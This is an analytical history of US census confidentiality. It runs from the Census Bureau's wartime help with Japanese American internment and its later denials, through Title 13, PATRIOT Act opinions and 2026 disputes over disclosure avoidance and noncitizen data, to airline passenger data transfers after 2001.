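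This appears to violate the wording of the statute, though Anderson and Seltzer do not call it a violation. The Commerce Secretary could release confidential records only at the request of the agency head, and the department sent the lists before it had that request. A shop that received an unwanted poster suffered no real harm. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that officials met every condition of Section 1402 simply because the section allowed disclosure.

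Only one of the nine requests failed, and it came from the Tennessee Valley Authority. A business association had collected much of the data the Authority wanted. Despite the census pledge, the Commerce Department and the Census Bureau were willing to hand over what the Bureau had collected, but they were reluctant to include the association's figures because they feared "severe criticism from the Industry". The Authority withdrew its request after informal talks.

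### The story of the refusal

From the 1960 census onwards, the Bureau used its supposed refusal to help the War Department as a selling point. Okamura reproduces a television announcement that Bureau spokespeople made in the same or similar words. According to the announcement, the Secretary of War asked for the names, addresses and ages of all Japanese Americans on the coast at a time of national hysteria, and the Bureau's decision not to supply them "was upheld". The announcement put the number of people interned at "several hundreds", but the actual number was about 120,000.

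Okamura accepted that, technically, the Bureau had not revealed names and addresses to the Army. But he objected that viewers would conclude that the Bureau had protected Japanese Americans, when its tabulations had helped the Army lock them up. Barabba partly gave way, writing to Okamura on 16 December 1980 that "a different account would be appropriate in the future".

The Bureau still repeated the old account in May 1988, when it wrote in a publication that the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census" because the law forbade any employee to reveal identifiable information. In fact, from 27 March 1942 until 1947 the law would have allowed the Bureau to give the War Department every name it asked for. The Bureau had specific reason to know this by 1988, because Barabba had discussed the suspension of confidentiality in his letter to Okamura.

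Okamura also argued that the 1942 tabulations were illegal. Dedrick began work before Congress changed the law, so the 1929 Act still limited census data to statistical purposes and banned detrimental use. Imprisonment was clearly a detriment, and Okamura wrote that the Bureau appeared to have broken the law on a massive scale. He gave little weight to the Bureau's boast that no employee had ever been charged with violating confidentiality, because the Attorney General, who would have had to prosecute, was himself involved in the removal.

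Barabba replied that Congress had put the detriment clause in the same section that let the census director send copies of individual returns to governors and courts. He read the clause as a warning to those recipients not to misuse identifiable records. He did not think it applied to totals that identified no one, even if an agency used them against a group. Okamura answered that no court had ever adopted this reading.

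Much depends on who "furnished" the information in the clause. If the word refers to residents answering the census, the clause protects their answers in whatever form the Bureau passes them on. If it refers to the director sending out copies, Barabba's reading is probably correct. The clause's position in section 18 favours Barabba, but section 11 of the same Act uses "furnished" for what people told the census, which favours Okamura.

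The limit to statistical purposes does not settle the matter either. The Army used the statistics it received to remove people from their homes, and that use would arguably qualify as statistical even under the definition Congress adopted in 2002, because the tabulations identified no one. The "raw files" Clark remembered could equally mean individual records or tables of block counts. If he saw individual records, the official who showed them to him broke the rule that only sworn census employees could examine them.

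The statistician Stephen Fienberg strongly criticised the Bureau's wartime conduct in his *Discussion* (2006), but he was prepared to start from the position that the Bureau had not directly violated the census law. That seems a fair judgement of the evidence, though it leaves Okamura's reading of the detriment clause untested.

Okamura was more interested in the next emergency than in punishing officials. Since no one could prevent Congress from passing another war powers act, he proposed a law to move all identifiable census records into the custody of the federal courts, which would seal them for a set period. The President could not then simply order an agency to open its files. Congress could still repeal the law, but officials would need the cooperation of a second branch to get the records.

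Okamura could not disprove Barabba's main factual claim, that there was no evidence of anyone releasing identifiable census information under the Second War Powers Act. Nobody outside the government produced such evidence for another 26 years.

### From the apology to the chief clerk's files

In March 2000 Anderson and Seltzer presented *After Pearl Harbor*, a paper on the use of census data against Japanese Americans, at a conference in Los Angeles. They had found that the Bureau released block-by-block data that alerted officials to Japanese American neighbourhoods, according to a later summary in Scientific American. On 24 March, the day before the presentation, the Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, sent his staff a statement about the same events.

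Prewitt wrote that senior staff had "proactively cooperated with the internment" and that the Bureau had been "less than forthcoming" about it for many years. He added that some of its documents would lead a reader to believe it had protected Japanese Americans' civil rights. On the Bureau's behalf, he joined the federal government's apology. He thought the evidence was less clear on whether anyone had illegally revealed individual records, and he asked for a presumption of innocence. But he said that even proof that no one had done so would not excuse the harm the tabulations had caused.

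Prewitt apologised while the Bureau was taking the 2000 census, and the timing had a practical purpose. In *Statistics in the National Interest* (2006), he recalls fearing that a public outcry over privacy would reduce the number of forms that people mailed back. Advocacy groups had pointed out to him that the Bureau had never apologised for its part in the removal. He made the apology against the advice of members of his senior staff. It may well have been sincere, but like the original pledge it was also meant to get people to answer the census.

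Six years later, after a controversy over tabulations of Arab Americans had revived the subject, Hermann Habermann, then a senior official at the Bureau, gave a fuller defence in an article on ethics and the release of data. He complained that "alternative histories" hinted at secret work programmes and "records pulled on the sly" while ignoring evidence in the record. He described the removal as "the common good as understood in 1942 by the government". He also argued that when governments use statistics to make decisions, some people inevitably benefit and others lose.

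Anderson and Seltzer accepted the last point for ordinary decisions, such as a formula that divides public money between districts. But the Army used counts of an ethnic group by block to find people and remove them, and they thought a statistical agency had a special duty to guard against that. They objected even more strongly to Habermann's account of the common good, which seemed to excuse the head of an agency for anything done on orders from above. Their argument is the stronger one here. A government's own view of the common good cannot be the test of whether its officials behaved well, because those officials would always pass.

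Anderson and Seltzer also thought Habermann focused too much on Dedrick, who was carrying out Capt's instructions. They admitted making the same mistake in their early work.

Anderson and Seltzer wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether the Bureau had released names. They questioned how thoroughly it had searched, though they had also published some evidence that the government had not used microdata against Japanese Americans. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Habermann replied that he and his colleagues had checked the sources Anderson and Seltzer cited, as well as the records of the Western Defense Command, the Army's chief of staff and the War Relocation Authority, which ran the camps. He said they had found no evidence that the Bureau had broken the law by disclosing identifiable information in 1942, and he asked to see any concrete evidence to the contrary. He conceded that the heads of statistical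 agencies could not use the law as an "inviolable shield" and might sometimes have to decide on ethical grounds whether to release data.

Anderson and Seltzer presented the evidence of the Washington list on 30 March 2007, in *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act*. They had found it by tracing how requests reached the Commerce Secretary. Letters from other departments went through the Commerce Department's chief clerk, whose files contained a copy of Morgenthau's request and memos showing that the Census Bureau had complied. The Bureau's memos carried the initials "JC", which Anderson and Seltzer identified as Capt's. The Commerce Department's papers indicated that the Bureau had also kept originals or copies of such correspondence, but Anderson and Seltzer could not find them in its archived records.

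The archives Habermann listed were sensible places to look for names given to the Army, but they were much less likely to hold a letter from the Treasury to the Commerce Department about residents of Washington. The discovery did not contradict his narrow claim, since the list dated from 1943 and was lawful, but it did contradict Barabba's claim that there was no evidence of any release. Prewitt called the new evidence convincing and said "That can no longer be said" of the Bureau's long-held belief that it had never released microdata.

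Anderson and Seltzer later wrote that evidence of wartime disclosures had been "forgotten, deliberately hidden, obfuscated, or otherwise lost". Kincannon replied by pointing to two documents dated 4 December 1942 in the Bureau's archived records, among the files of Philip Hauser, a former deputy director. The documents list the Bureau's war work during 1942, which Kincannon says included disclosures of both demographic and economic microdata.

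This is a good argument against a deliberate cover-up, because someone trying to hide the disclosures would probably have removed the lists. But it makes the Bureau's denials look worse in another way, because the papers that contradicted Barabba's claim were in the Bureau's own records and its officials had either not read them or not understood them. The lists predate Morgenthau's request by eight months, which gives some support to Seltzer's guess that the Bureau had made such disclosures before. Kincannon does not say which people the demographic records described.

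### Whether a lawful disclosure can be a breach

In 2007 the Bureau and its critics agreed that the Washington list had been legal. Christa Jones, who spoke for the Bureau, stressed this and said privacy protections had since become far stronger. Anderson and Seltzer also said the Bureau had broken no law, but called on it to disavow its earlier denials. The ACLU and two other civil-liberties groups were unimpressed that the list had been legal, because officials had also considered the internment legal.

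*Census Privacy*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), goes further and lists the disclosure to the Secret Service among the times the Bureau "breached its duty" to people who answered the census. If EPIC means the Bureau's duty under the census law in August 1943, this is wrong, because Congress had lifted that duty for any request that met the terms of Section 1402.

The charge is much stronger if the Bureau's duty came from what it told people when it collected their answers. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Data comes from people* quotes the instructions for the 1940 census, which prompted enumerators to explain that the information was "STRICTLY CONFIDENTIAL". Enumerators were also to give three more specific assurances, which are compared with the two disclosures below.

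| Assurance in 1940 | Counts for the Army, 1942 | List for the Secret Service, 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Only sworn census employees would have access to the information | Probably kept, unless the files Clark saw were individual records | Broken |
| The Bureau would use it only for statistical purposes | Disputed, since the Army received statistics but used them to remove people | Broken |
| No one would use it in a way that could harm individuals' interests | Broken | Broken as worded, though no one has documented harm to a person on the list |

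The Bureau's defenders could correctly answer that every official assurance is legally subject to the law, and that an enumerator has no power to promise what a future Congress will do. But the instructions did not tell enumerators to add "unless Congress decides otherwise", and people who had answered in 1940 could not take their answers back in 1942. Ordinarily only the person who has received a promise can release the other side from it. Here one part of the government cancelled a promise that another part had made, without asking the people who had relied on it.

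An emergency can sometimes justify breaking a promise, but the promise is still broken, and the justification requires some connection between the emergency and the people whose answers the government used. That connection was very weak for the Washington list, because the threat was 17 months old and the man who had made it was in hospital.

Fienberg made the same distinction between law and ethics when he judged the Bureau's conduct in 1941 and 1942 unethical "by today's standards", even if it was legal. For the third assurance, at least, the conduct can also be judged by a standard of its own time, because the Bureau told residents in 1940 that no one would use their answers to harm them. On that point, Fienberg's judgment does not depend on rules that officials did not have.

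*Public Management of Big Data* (Anderson, 2015) calls the use of census data in the 1942 removal "extra-constitutional". If Anderson is right, neither the 1929 Act nor Section 1402 could have made it lawful, because a statute cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. The courts never decided this question for census records. Okamura noted that no one had challenged the Second War Powers Act's census provisions in court, and warned that Congress could easily suspend confidentiality again.

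The disclosure broke a promise to the 79 people on the Washington list, but they had no claim under the census law because Congress had authorised it. They also had little chance of raising any other objection, because no one had to tell them about the disclosure.

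## How census confidentiality was rebuilt and tested, 1947 to 2026

Census confidentiality returned after the war without Congress passing a new law. Section 1402 expired in March 1947, and the 1929 limits on use and access again applied to everything in the Census Bureau's files.

In an early test that year, Attorney General Tom Clark asked the Commerce Department, on the FBI's behalf, for census information about certain individuals. The department refused. Clark had watched a census official pull out files on Japanese Americans in 1942, before he became Attorney General.

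In 1954 Congress moved the census laws into Title 13 of the United States Code. Section 9 kept the 1929 rules on use, publication and access almost word for word, while section 8 kept much of the old discretion to give out individual records. In 1958 a federal judge in New York refused to make the Commerce Department hand companies' census reports to the Justice Department without "a clear Congressional grant". Government lawyers later relied heavily on that idea.

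### The copy in the company's files

Title 13 protected the census reports held by the Bureau but left a gap for the copies that companies kept. The gap had not mattered while disputes concerned the Bureau's own records. When the Federal Trade Commission investigated the St. Regis Paper Company, it could not get the company's original reports, so it demanded the copies St. Regis had kept. St. Regis objected, citing the promise on the census form that its report could not be used for taxation, regulation or investigation.

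In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. Clark, by then a justice, wrote the opinion, reasoning that Congress had restricted what officials could do with the reports they received but had not protected copies that companies kept. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black accused the government of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise".

Clark's reading fitted the text, but a company that had read the form could fairly feel cheated. Congress evidently agreed with Black, because it changed the law within a year. Section 9 now makes retained copies "immune from legal process" and forbids any federal agency to demand them, except the Commerce Secretary for census work. The amendment protects individuals' copies as well as companies', but not the underlying facts, so an investigator can still ask for the ledger a company used to fill in its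 form.

### Fewer exceptions

In 1976, Congress removed the discretionary power in section 8 to send individual returns to governors and courts, and limited copies to the person who had answered or that person's heirs and agents. Hawes and colleagues place the change in a decade of new concern about government databases. In 1977, a federal privacy commission proposed that agencies keep research and statistics apart from decisions about individuals, a principle it called functional separation.

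In 1980 FBI agents came to the Census Bureau's Colorado Springs office with a search warrant for census documents. A census worker held them off until her superiors had settled the matter with the FBI, and the agents got no confidential information.

More sympathetic requests failed too. Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver believed that the 1980 census had missed some of their residents, and wanted the Bureau's address lists to prove it. The county requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the city sought them as evidence in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against both in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), holding that Congress had meant "to preclude all disclosure of raw census data", including address lists as well as completed forms.

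The table sets the law that protected people who answered in 1940 beside the law in force in 2026.

| | 1940 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of answers | Statistical purposes | Statistical purposes |
| Who may read individual forms | Sworn census employees | Sworn census staff, plus exceptions that Congress has listed |
| Release at officials' discretion | To governors, courts and some individuals | None; people can request their own records |
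| Copies that people keep | No express protection | Immune from legal process |
| Maximum prison term for disclosure | Two years | Five years |
| Who can repeal the protection | Congress, by ordinary vote | Congress, by ordinary vote |

The listed exceptions are narrow. For example, they let the Bureau share some business data with two other statistical agencies and some address information with local officials who help prepare the count. Title 13 sets a maximum fine of $5,000 for disclosure, but a general federal sentencing law raises the maximum to $250,000.

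The ban on using information to a person's detriment also survives, but it now applies to information "furnished under this section", meaning section 8, which governs what the Commerce Secretary gives out. This wording fits well with Barabba's view, in his old argument with Okamura, that the clause was aimed at recipients. But section 8 also covers statistical tables, so the clause could arguably forbid an agency to use a table against the people it describes, which was Okamura's main concern. The criminal penalty covers only breaches of section 9, and it is hard to see who would enforce the ban against an agency that had received a table lawfully.

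In January 2026 the Bureau deleted a regulation that repeated this ban. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that the statute needs no regulation to take effect. That is correct, and the deletion changed no one's rights.

Two later laws extended the census approach to other agencies. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 covers data that any federal agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality for statistical use only. Its definition of statistical purposes comes almost unchanged from a 1997 order by the president's budget office. The Evidence Act, which Congress passed in 2018, made protecting the trust of people who supply information one of a statistical agency's four basic duties.

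These legal protections have probably not reassured many people. Hawes and colleagues cite tests in which respondents read a confidentiality pledge and still expected the government to share their answers, and earlier research in which stronger assurances seemed to increase distrust. In 2018, 28% of people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their 2020 answers confidential, according to a report from the first Trump administration cited by OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster.

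### What the PATRIOT Act opened

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which created new investigative powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 508 weakened the confidentiality of education surveys, much as Section 1402 had weakened that of the census. In a terrorism investigation, a senior Justice Department official could now ask a court for an order to collect the Education Department's records from its surveys of schools and students, "notwithstanding" the laws that had kept them confidential. The request was ex parte, meaning that the judge heard only the government's side.

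This was stricter than the 1942 law, which had required no judge and covered anything connected with the war. But people had answered those surveys under a statutory promise, and Congress changed its terms afterward. When Congress replaced section 508 in 2002, it kept a similar power.

Section 215 was broader and vaguer. It let the FBI seek a secret court's order for "any tangible things", including records and documents, for certain terrorism and intelligence investigations, and the government later relied on it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. A census form is a tangible thing, and Congress had not mentioned the census in the Act, so before the 2010 count the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department whether investigators could use Section 215 to get people's answers.

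The question went to the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch unless the office withdraws them or the President or Attorney General overrules them. In *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), the office admitted that section 215 could be read to conflict with Title 13. It rejected that reading because the executive branch had presumed for more than sixty years that a law does not override census confidentiality unless Congress clearly states that it does.

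The leading precedent was a 1944 decision by the Acting Attorney General that the Archivist of the United States could not open old census records. A 1934 law had put the Archivist in charge of all government records, let him make rules for their use, and repealed "all" inconsistent laws on the custody of official papers. The Acting Attorney General accepted that the census records could move to the National Archives, but he said it would take "very clear language" in a general records law to show that Congress meant to abandon census confidentiality. When he wrote this, the government was disclosing census records under Section 1402, which specifically allowed it.

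A repeal of "all" inconsistent laws had not been clear enough in 1944, and section 215 repealed nothing, so it was an easy case. The office also pointed to section 508 of the same Act, where Congress had opened confidential education surveys held by a federal department. Congress had expressly relaxed grand jury secrecy too, so it knew how to lift confidentiality when it meant to. When Congress amended section 215 in 2006, it required senior FBI approval for requests for library, gun-sale, tax, education and medical records. The list omitted census forms, which suggested to the office that nobody in Congress thought section 215 reached them.

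The Justice Department's National Security Division, which represents the government before the secret court, disagreed. It argued that section 215 might allow an order compelling the Commerce Secretary to produce census answers, relying partly on a clause giving the Act's provisions "maximum effect". The office answered that this clause applied only if a court had struck down part of the Act, which is plainly what its wording means. The FBI, whose complaints had helped start the campaign against census confidentiality in 1939, sided with the Commerce Department.

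The division had stronger evidence in the debates of 2001. Senator Russ Feingold proposed an amendment exempting records that other federal or state laws protected from investigators. Senator Orrin Hatch objected that those laws would then hinder national security, and the amendment failed. One could easily conclude that Congress had considered and rejected keeping the older protections. The office replied that neither side had mentioned the census. This answer works only if one already accepts the presumption, because otherwise Congress's rejection of a general exemption would count against protecting any of these records, including census forms.

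The office therefore relied mostly on the presumption, and it applied its argument only to the census. It expressly left open whether section 215 overrode other confidentiality laws, and it did not consider census information that investigators might obtain from someone outside the Commerce Department or by intercepting communications.

It is also not always obvious which words are clear enough to override census confidentiality. In a 1999 opinion, the same office considered a statute that barred any restriction on sending information about immigration status to the immigration service, "notwithstanding" any other law. The office held that even this left Title 13 intact, because Congress had aimed the ban at restrictions imposed by officials and by state and local governments, and had not authorised anyone to disclose what a federal statute kept secret. In 1973, however, it had found a general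 archives law clear enough, although that law did not single out the census, and advised that the Archivist could open census records after 50 years. In 1978 Congress acted to preserve an agreement that kept them closed for 72 years.

The 1999 opinion also described wording that would have overridden census confidentiality, a provision that officials "may provide information, without restriction" notwithstanding any law. The wording of Section 1402, enacted in 1942, was very close to this. The presumption can stop officials from reading a repeal into a vague emergency law, but Congress could still repeal confidentiality by using wording like Section 1402's.

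### An opinion that officials would not repeat

The 2010 opinion became public only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fought a four-year lawsuit over government records. The lawsuit also revealed that the National Security Division had cited the opinion to the secret court as the department's legal position while arguing an unrelated point. EFF took this as confirmation that the division had to follow the opinion even though the division had dissented from it.

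In 2018 the Trump administration was trying to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, a plan the Supreme Court later blocked. Representative Jimmy Gomez asked the Justice Department whether it still agreed with the opinion. An aide to John Gore, the acting head of the Civil Rights Division, drafted a reply promising only to obey all confidentiality laws. The aide wrote in an email that he did not want to say too much because the issues in the opinion might be debated again.

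A former official of the division told reporters he was hesitant to read much into this, but noted that the department had passed up a chance to be reassuring. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* quotes both men. The email did not weaken the opinion, and section 215 lapsed in 2020. But a promise to obey "all laws" offers much less protection when people disagree about what the laws mean.

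### Tables that needed no new law

While lawyers were debating access to individual forms, the Department of Homeland Security and one of its predecessors got information about Arab Americans from the Census Bureau by asking for it. In August 2002 the bureau supplied a list of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. In December 2003 it supplied counts by postal code, divided into categories such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Syrian. Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs and leaflets in Arabic.

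The figures came from tables that the Bureau had already published and that named no one, so sharing them required neither an amendment to Title 13 nor a gap in it. EPIC, which uncovered the transfers through a request for government records, says the department acquired the data "improperly". That is hard to support as a legal claim, since anyone could have compiled the same tables, but it is stronger as a criticism of the Bureau's conduct. The Bureau had apologised only two years earlier for tabulating an ethnic group for a security agency, and the stated purpose does not explain why officials needed to distinguish Syrians from Egyptians by postal code.

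No one has shown that officials used the tables to find or question anybody, and figures by postal code are much coarser than the block counts of 1942. The Bureau responded in 2004 by changing its policy on sensitive data, an internal safeguard that a later director could change just as easily.

### An order against statistical noise

A table can expose a person without naming them. If a block has one resident aged 90, any neighbour who knows her age can find the race she reported in a table of age by race. To prevent this, the Bureau has mainly left such figures out (suppression), merged them into larger groups or areas (coarsening), or altered some published figures at random so that the neighbour cannot be sure a count of one is real (noise infusion). For the 2020 census, it set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's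 answers can affect the published results.

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary banned noise infusion. The department's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), provides that it "shall not be used for any statistical product", makes coarsening the preferred method, and allows suppression as a last resort. The ban took effect at once and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

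Noise makes some figures for small places wrong, which is a real argument against it, and state officials in Alabama had sued to keep it out of the data used to draw voting districts. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau attributes the change to concern that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The new policy also forbids older methods, including swapping records between places and publishing synthetic data.

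One critique, the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), predicts that the order will bring less detail, less privacy, or both. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" and that most political mapmakers would find the resulting data unusable (carried by Michigan Public as *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, think the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

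Title 13 still forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person, and the order does not purport to override any statute. The Bureau can keep its promise if it publishes much less. The promise is at risk if politicians and researchers press for the usual detail after the Bureau has lost its main way of disguising it.

For the kind of harm done in 1942, the order may matter less than its critics suggest. Noise hides individuals but leaves the count of a large group in a neighbourhood roughly right, whereas coarsening could remove the neighbourhood figure altogether. Neither method alters the confidential file from which the Bureau makes its tables. The order does show that a technical protection can be easier to remove than a legal one. Congress had to repeal the use limit in 1942, but one cabinet member ended the use of noise with an administrative order, and a successor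 could restore it the same way.

### Who counts as an insider

In August 2026 the Bureau published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election*, an unsigned seven-page brief. Its analysts had linked a commercial voter file to federal records, including immigration, visa and Social Security records, according to CREW, a watchdog group. They classed more than 128 million voter records as belonging to citizens and just over 24,000 as belonging to noncitizens, with 32 million still to analyse.

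The 24,000 are about one in 5,300 of the records classified, so a very small rate of false matches could account for all of them. Amy O'Hara, who once ran the Bureau's centre for such records, warned of this risk in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

The staffing matters more for confidentiality. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), a team that included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, did the work instead of career civil servants. Title 13 lets only sworn staff see individual records, but it also lets the Commerce Secretary swear in temporary staff from other agencies and private organisations, so the strictness of the ban depends on who is chosen to take the oath.

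Other agencies have had a similar dispute under the Privacy Act, which lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their work. In 2025 the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services gave sensitive data to people from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by Trump. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026) reported that a federal judge found how the agencies shared the data "inconsistent" with privacy law, but left open whether those people were agency employees.

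The purpose of the voter data had also shifted. The head of Data-Clear, the firm that supplied it, told News From The States that she had provided it in 2024 for a project to avoid undercounting minority voters in 2030. She was surprised to see it in a study of noncitizens.

The American Statistical Association (2026) called on the Bureau to renounce the work, which it described as serving "non-statistical purposes". This probably stretches the legal term, because a published total that identifies no one is a statistic under the 2002 definition, even if it is poor or partisan. Passing the 24,000 linked records to prosecutors would be non-statistical, because the government would then use them to make decisions about particular people.

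As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that this has happened, or that an enforcement agency has obtained individual Title 13 records since the Bureau's wartime disclosures ended. This is limited reassurance, because the Washington list stayed hidden for more than sixty years.

### A question about legal status

The next dispute is about what the Bureau should collect. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed new rules on whom the 2030 census should count, with comments due by 13 October. The Bureau would leave out undocumented immigrants and other noncitizens without permanent residency, arguing that they are "not true inhabitants". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the proposal would also add a citizenship question. Florida's Attorney General has petitioned for a question on everyone's immigration status.

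Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) predicts many lawsuits, because the Fourteenth Amendment bases seats in Congress on the "whole number of persons in each State". The plan would create a confidentiality risk even if the courts approved it and every official obeyed Title 13. To leave people out by legal status, the Bureau would have to learn each person's status, either by asking or by matching census answers to other agencies' files. Its records would then contain something close to a national list of noncitizens with their addresses. Title 13 would protect that list, but Congress could amend or repeal that protection.

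CREW (2026) asked the Department of Homeland Security for its data-sharing agreements with the Bureau, and the department replied that it could not identify any. The Bureau can lawfully receive immigration records for statistical work, but without seeing an agreement, outsiders cannot tell which records would be shared or under what limits.

### Tax addresses without a war

Tax records allow a closer look at a statutory promise of confidentiality under pressure, because immigration authorities did obtain individual records. Since 1976 federal law has made tax information confidential unless an exception applies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged undocumented immigrants to file returns, and many gave it their current addresses, understanding that it would not share this information with immigration officers.

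In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed to share taxpayers' addresses under an existing exception to tax confidentiality for non-tax criminal investigations. Deportation is usually a civil matter, but wilfully staying in the country after a final order to leave is a crime, and the government said it was investigating that crime. That summer Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS matched and delivered about 47,000.

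A request under the exception must give the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant to the investigation. Requiring an address makes little sense if the purpose is to learn where people live, which suggests that Congress was thinking of people investigators had already found.

Courts disagreed about the agreement. A federal judge in Washington refused to block it in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld her decision in February 2026, holding that the exception could cover addresses. In a separate case, another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted the sharing in November 2025 because the IRS had not made sure that ICE's requests met the conditions. In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE from using the addresses. Later that month, Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by giving ICE a taxpayer's address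 when ICE had not supplied a valid address for that person.

Title 13 has no exception for criminal investigations, so officials could not use the same route to get census answers. The tax case resembles the wartime transfers of business lists, when the Commerce Department sent records before receiving the request the law required. In 2025, however, the main protection was still in force, and outsiders learned of the transfer soon enough to sue. But ICE had held the addresses for more than three months before the first court order against the sharing.

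## Airline and telephone customers' data after 11 September 2001

The government made the promises that covered census and tax records, but companies make their own promises about customers' data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies sought data covered by many of these promises. Airlines gave agencies and contractors millions of passenger records, sometimes just because an official asked. Telephone companies helped the National Security Agency (NSA) with surveillance that no court had approved. Customers sued companies in both industries, and the courts dismissed these claims for very different reasons.

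### JetBlue and the Pentagon contractor

After the attacks, Torch Concepts, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, offered the Defense Department a way to predict which people seeking entry to military bases might be dangerous. To test it, Torch needed a large national database of personal details. The *Report to the Public on Events Surrounding jetBlue Data Transfer* (2004), from the Privacy Office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), describes how Torch got one. Federal agencies gave Torch no data. American and Delta turned it down, and at least one airline said it would not share data unless the Department of Transportation or its new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) approved. Torch then asked members of Congress to intervene and held a series of meetings with transportation officials.

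On 30 July 2002 a relatively new TSA employee sent JetBlue a written request, apparently without approval from senior officials. JetBlue agreed, and in September its contractor Acxiom sent Torch five million records on more than 1.5 million passengers, with their names, addresses, telephone numbers and some details of their trips. Torch does not seem to have paid for these records. The next month it bought more information from Acxiom, including passengers' Social Security numbers, occupations and number of children.

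JetBlue had promised in its privacy policy not to share personal information with third parties. The transfer became public a year later, when campaigners found a Torch slide presentation online. One slide showed a traveller's addresses and Social Security numbers, apparently without the name. JetBlue's chief executive, David Neeleman, said he had not known about the transfer but accepted that it broke the policy. He said he could understand the decision because everyone at "New York's hometown airline" had been anxious to help the government improve security.

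The privacy office concluded that JetBlue would probably not have shared the data without the TSA's involvement, and that TSA employees had arguably misused the agency's oversight role. But it found that they had not violated the Privacy Act, the main law on the government's own files, because the records went from one company to another and the TSA never held them. The TSA could therefore arrange a transfer without the act applying.

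### Northwest and NASA

Northwest Airlines had worded its promise more evasively. Its *nwa.com Reservations, CyberSavers, and WorldPerks Award Travel Reservations Privacy Policy*, in the version posted in December 2001, said that customers controlled the use of the information they provided. Northwest would give hotels, car rental agencies and any "other involved third party" only what they needed to arrange a trip. The policy also said that Northwest did not sell customers' names or private details, with the word "sell" emphasized.

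That same month NASA asked Northwest for its passenger records from July, August and September 2001. NASA's researchers wanted to know whether their methods for spotting anomalies in scientific data could also pick out dangerous passengers. Northwest supplied names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries on compact discs. The privacy group EPIC said more than 10 million people may have been affected.

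NASA abandoned the study and returned the discs in September 2003, as the JetBlue story was breaking. That month a Northwest spokesman assured the *New York Times* that the airline did not give such information to anyone. Northwest's chief executive gave a similar assurance to a Rotary Club meeting. The airline admitted the transfer the following January and said that neither man had known about it.

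The FBI also received passenger data. EPIC's *Northwest Airlines' Disclosure of Passenger Data to Federal Agencies* reports an internal NASA email in which a researcher wrote that Northwest had given the bureau a full year of data on 6,000 discs. According to HeraldNet's *Airlines admit sharing data on passengers*, several airlines told reporters that they had complied with FBI requests because the bureau issued subpoenas and because they felt a duty to help. The bureau's own papers differ somewhat from that account. The Southeast Missourian's *FBI keeping records on millions of air travelers* reported that the FBI asked for and got records from a number of airlines, and obtained one set through a grand jury subpoena. It collected 82.1 million "passenger manifests", which must mean individual entries, since airlines operate far fewer flights than that in a year. NASA returned its discs and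 Torch said it had destroyed its data, but the FBI said federal rules required it to keep its records.

### Whether a privacy policy is a contract

Passengers sued both airlines for breach of contract, and judges disagreed about whether there was a contract. In June 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota, Paul Magnuson, ruled for Northwest. *The value of privacy policies*, an article on the technology site LWN.net, quotes his two reasons. First, Northwest had kept discretion over which information was "relevant" and which third parties might need it, so it had not made a definite offer. Second, the passengers had not alleged that they read the policy, so they could not have accepted an offer.

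In September 2004, a second judge reached the same result in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota. He held that "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims". The passengers had already dropped their contract claim, so no one argued against this view.

Judge Carol Bagley Amon of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York was more receptive to the contract argument in *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005). She accepted, for the purposes of JetBlue's motion to dismiss, that a passenger who relied on the airline's privacy policy when booking a flight could have formed a contract with JetBlue. She thought Magnuson had read the pleadings too narrowly, and that the court could determine later whether some passengers had not read the policy.

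The claim still failed, because New York law also requires damages. At the hearing Amon pressed the passengers' lawyer to say what they had lost. He named their privacy, and then perhaps the economic value of their information. She held that contract law compensates only for economic loss, which does not include the loss of privacy. She also did not believe that Torch would otherwise have bought the data from each passenger.

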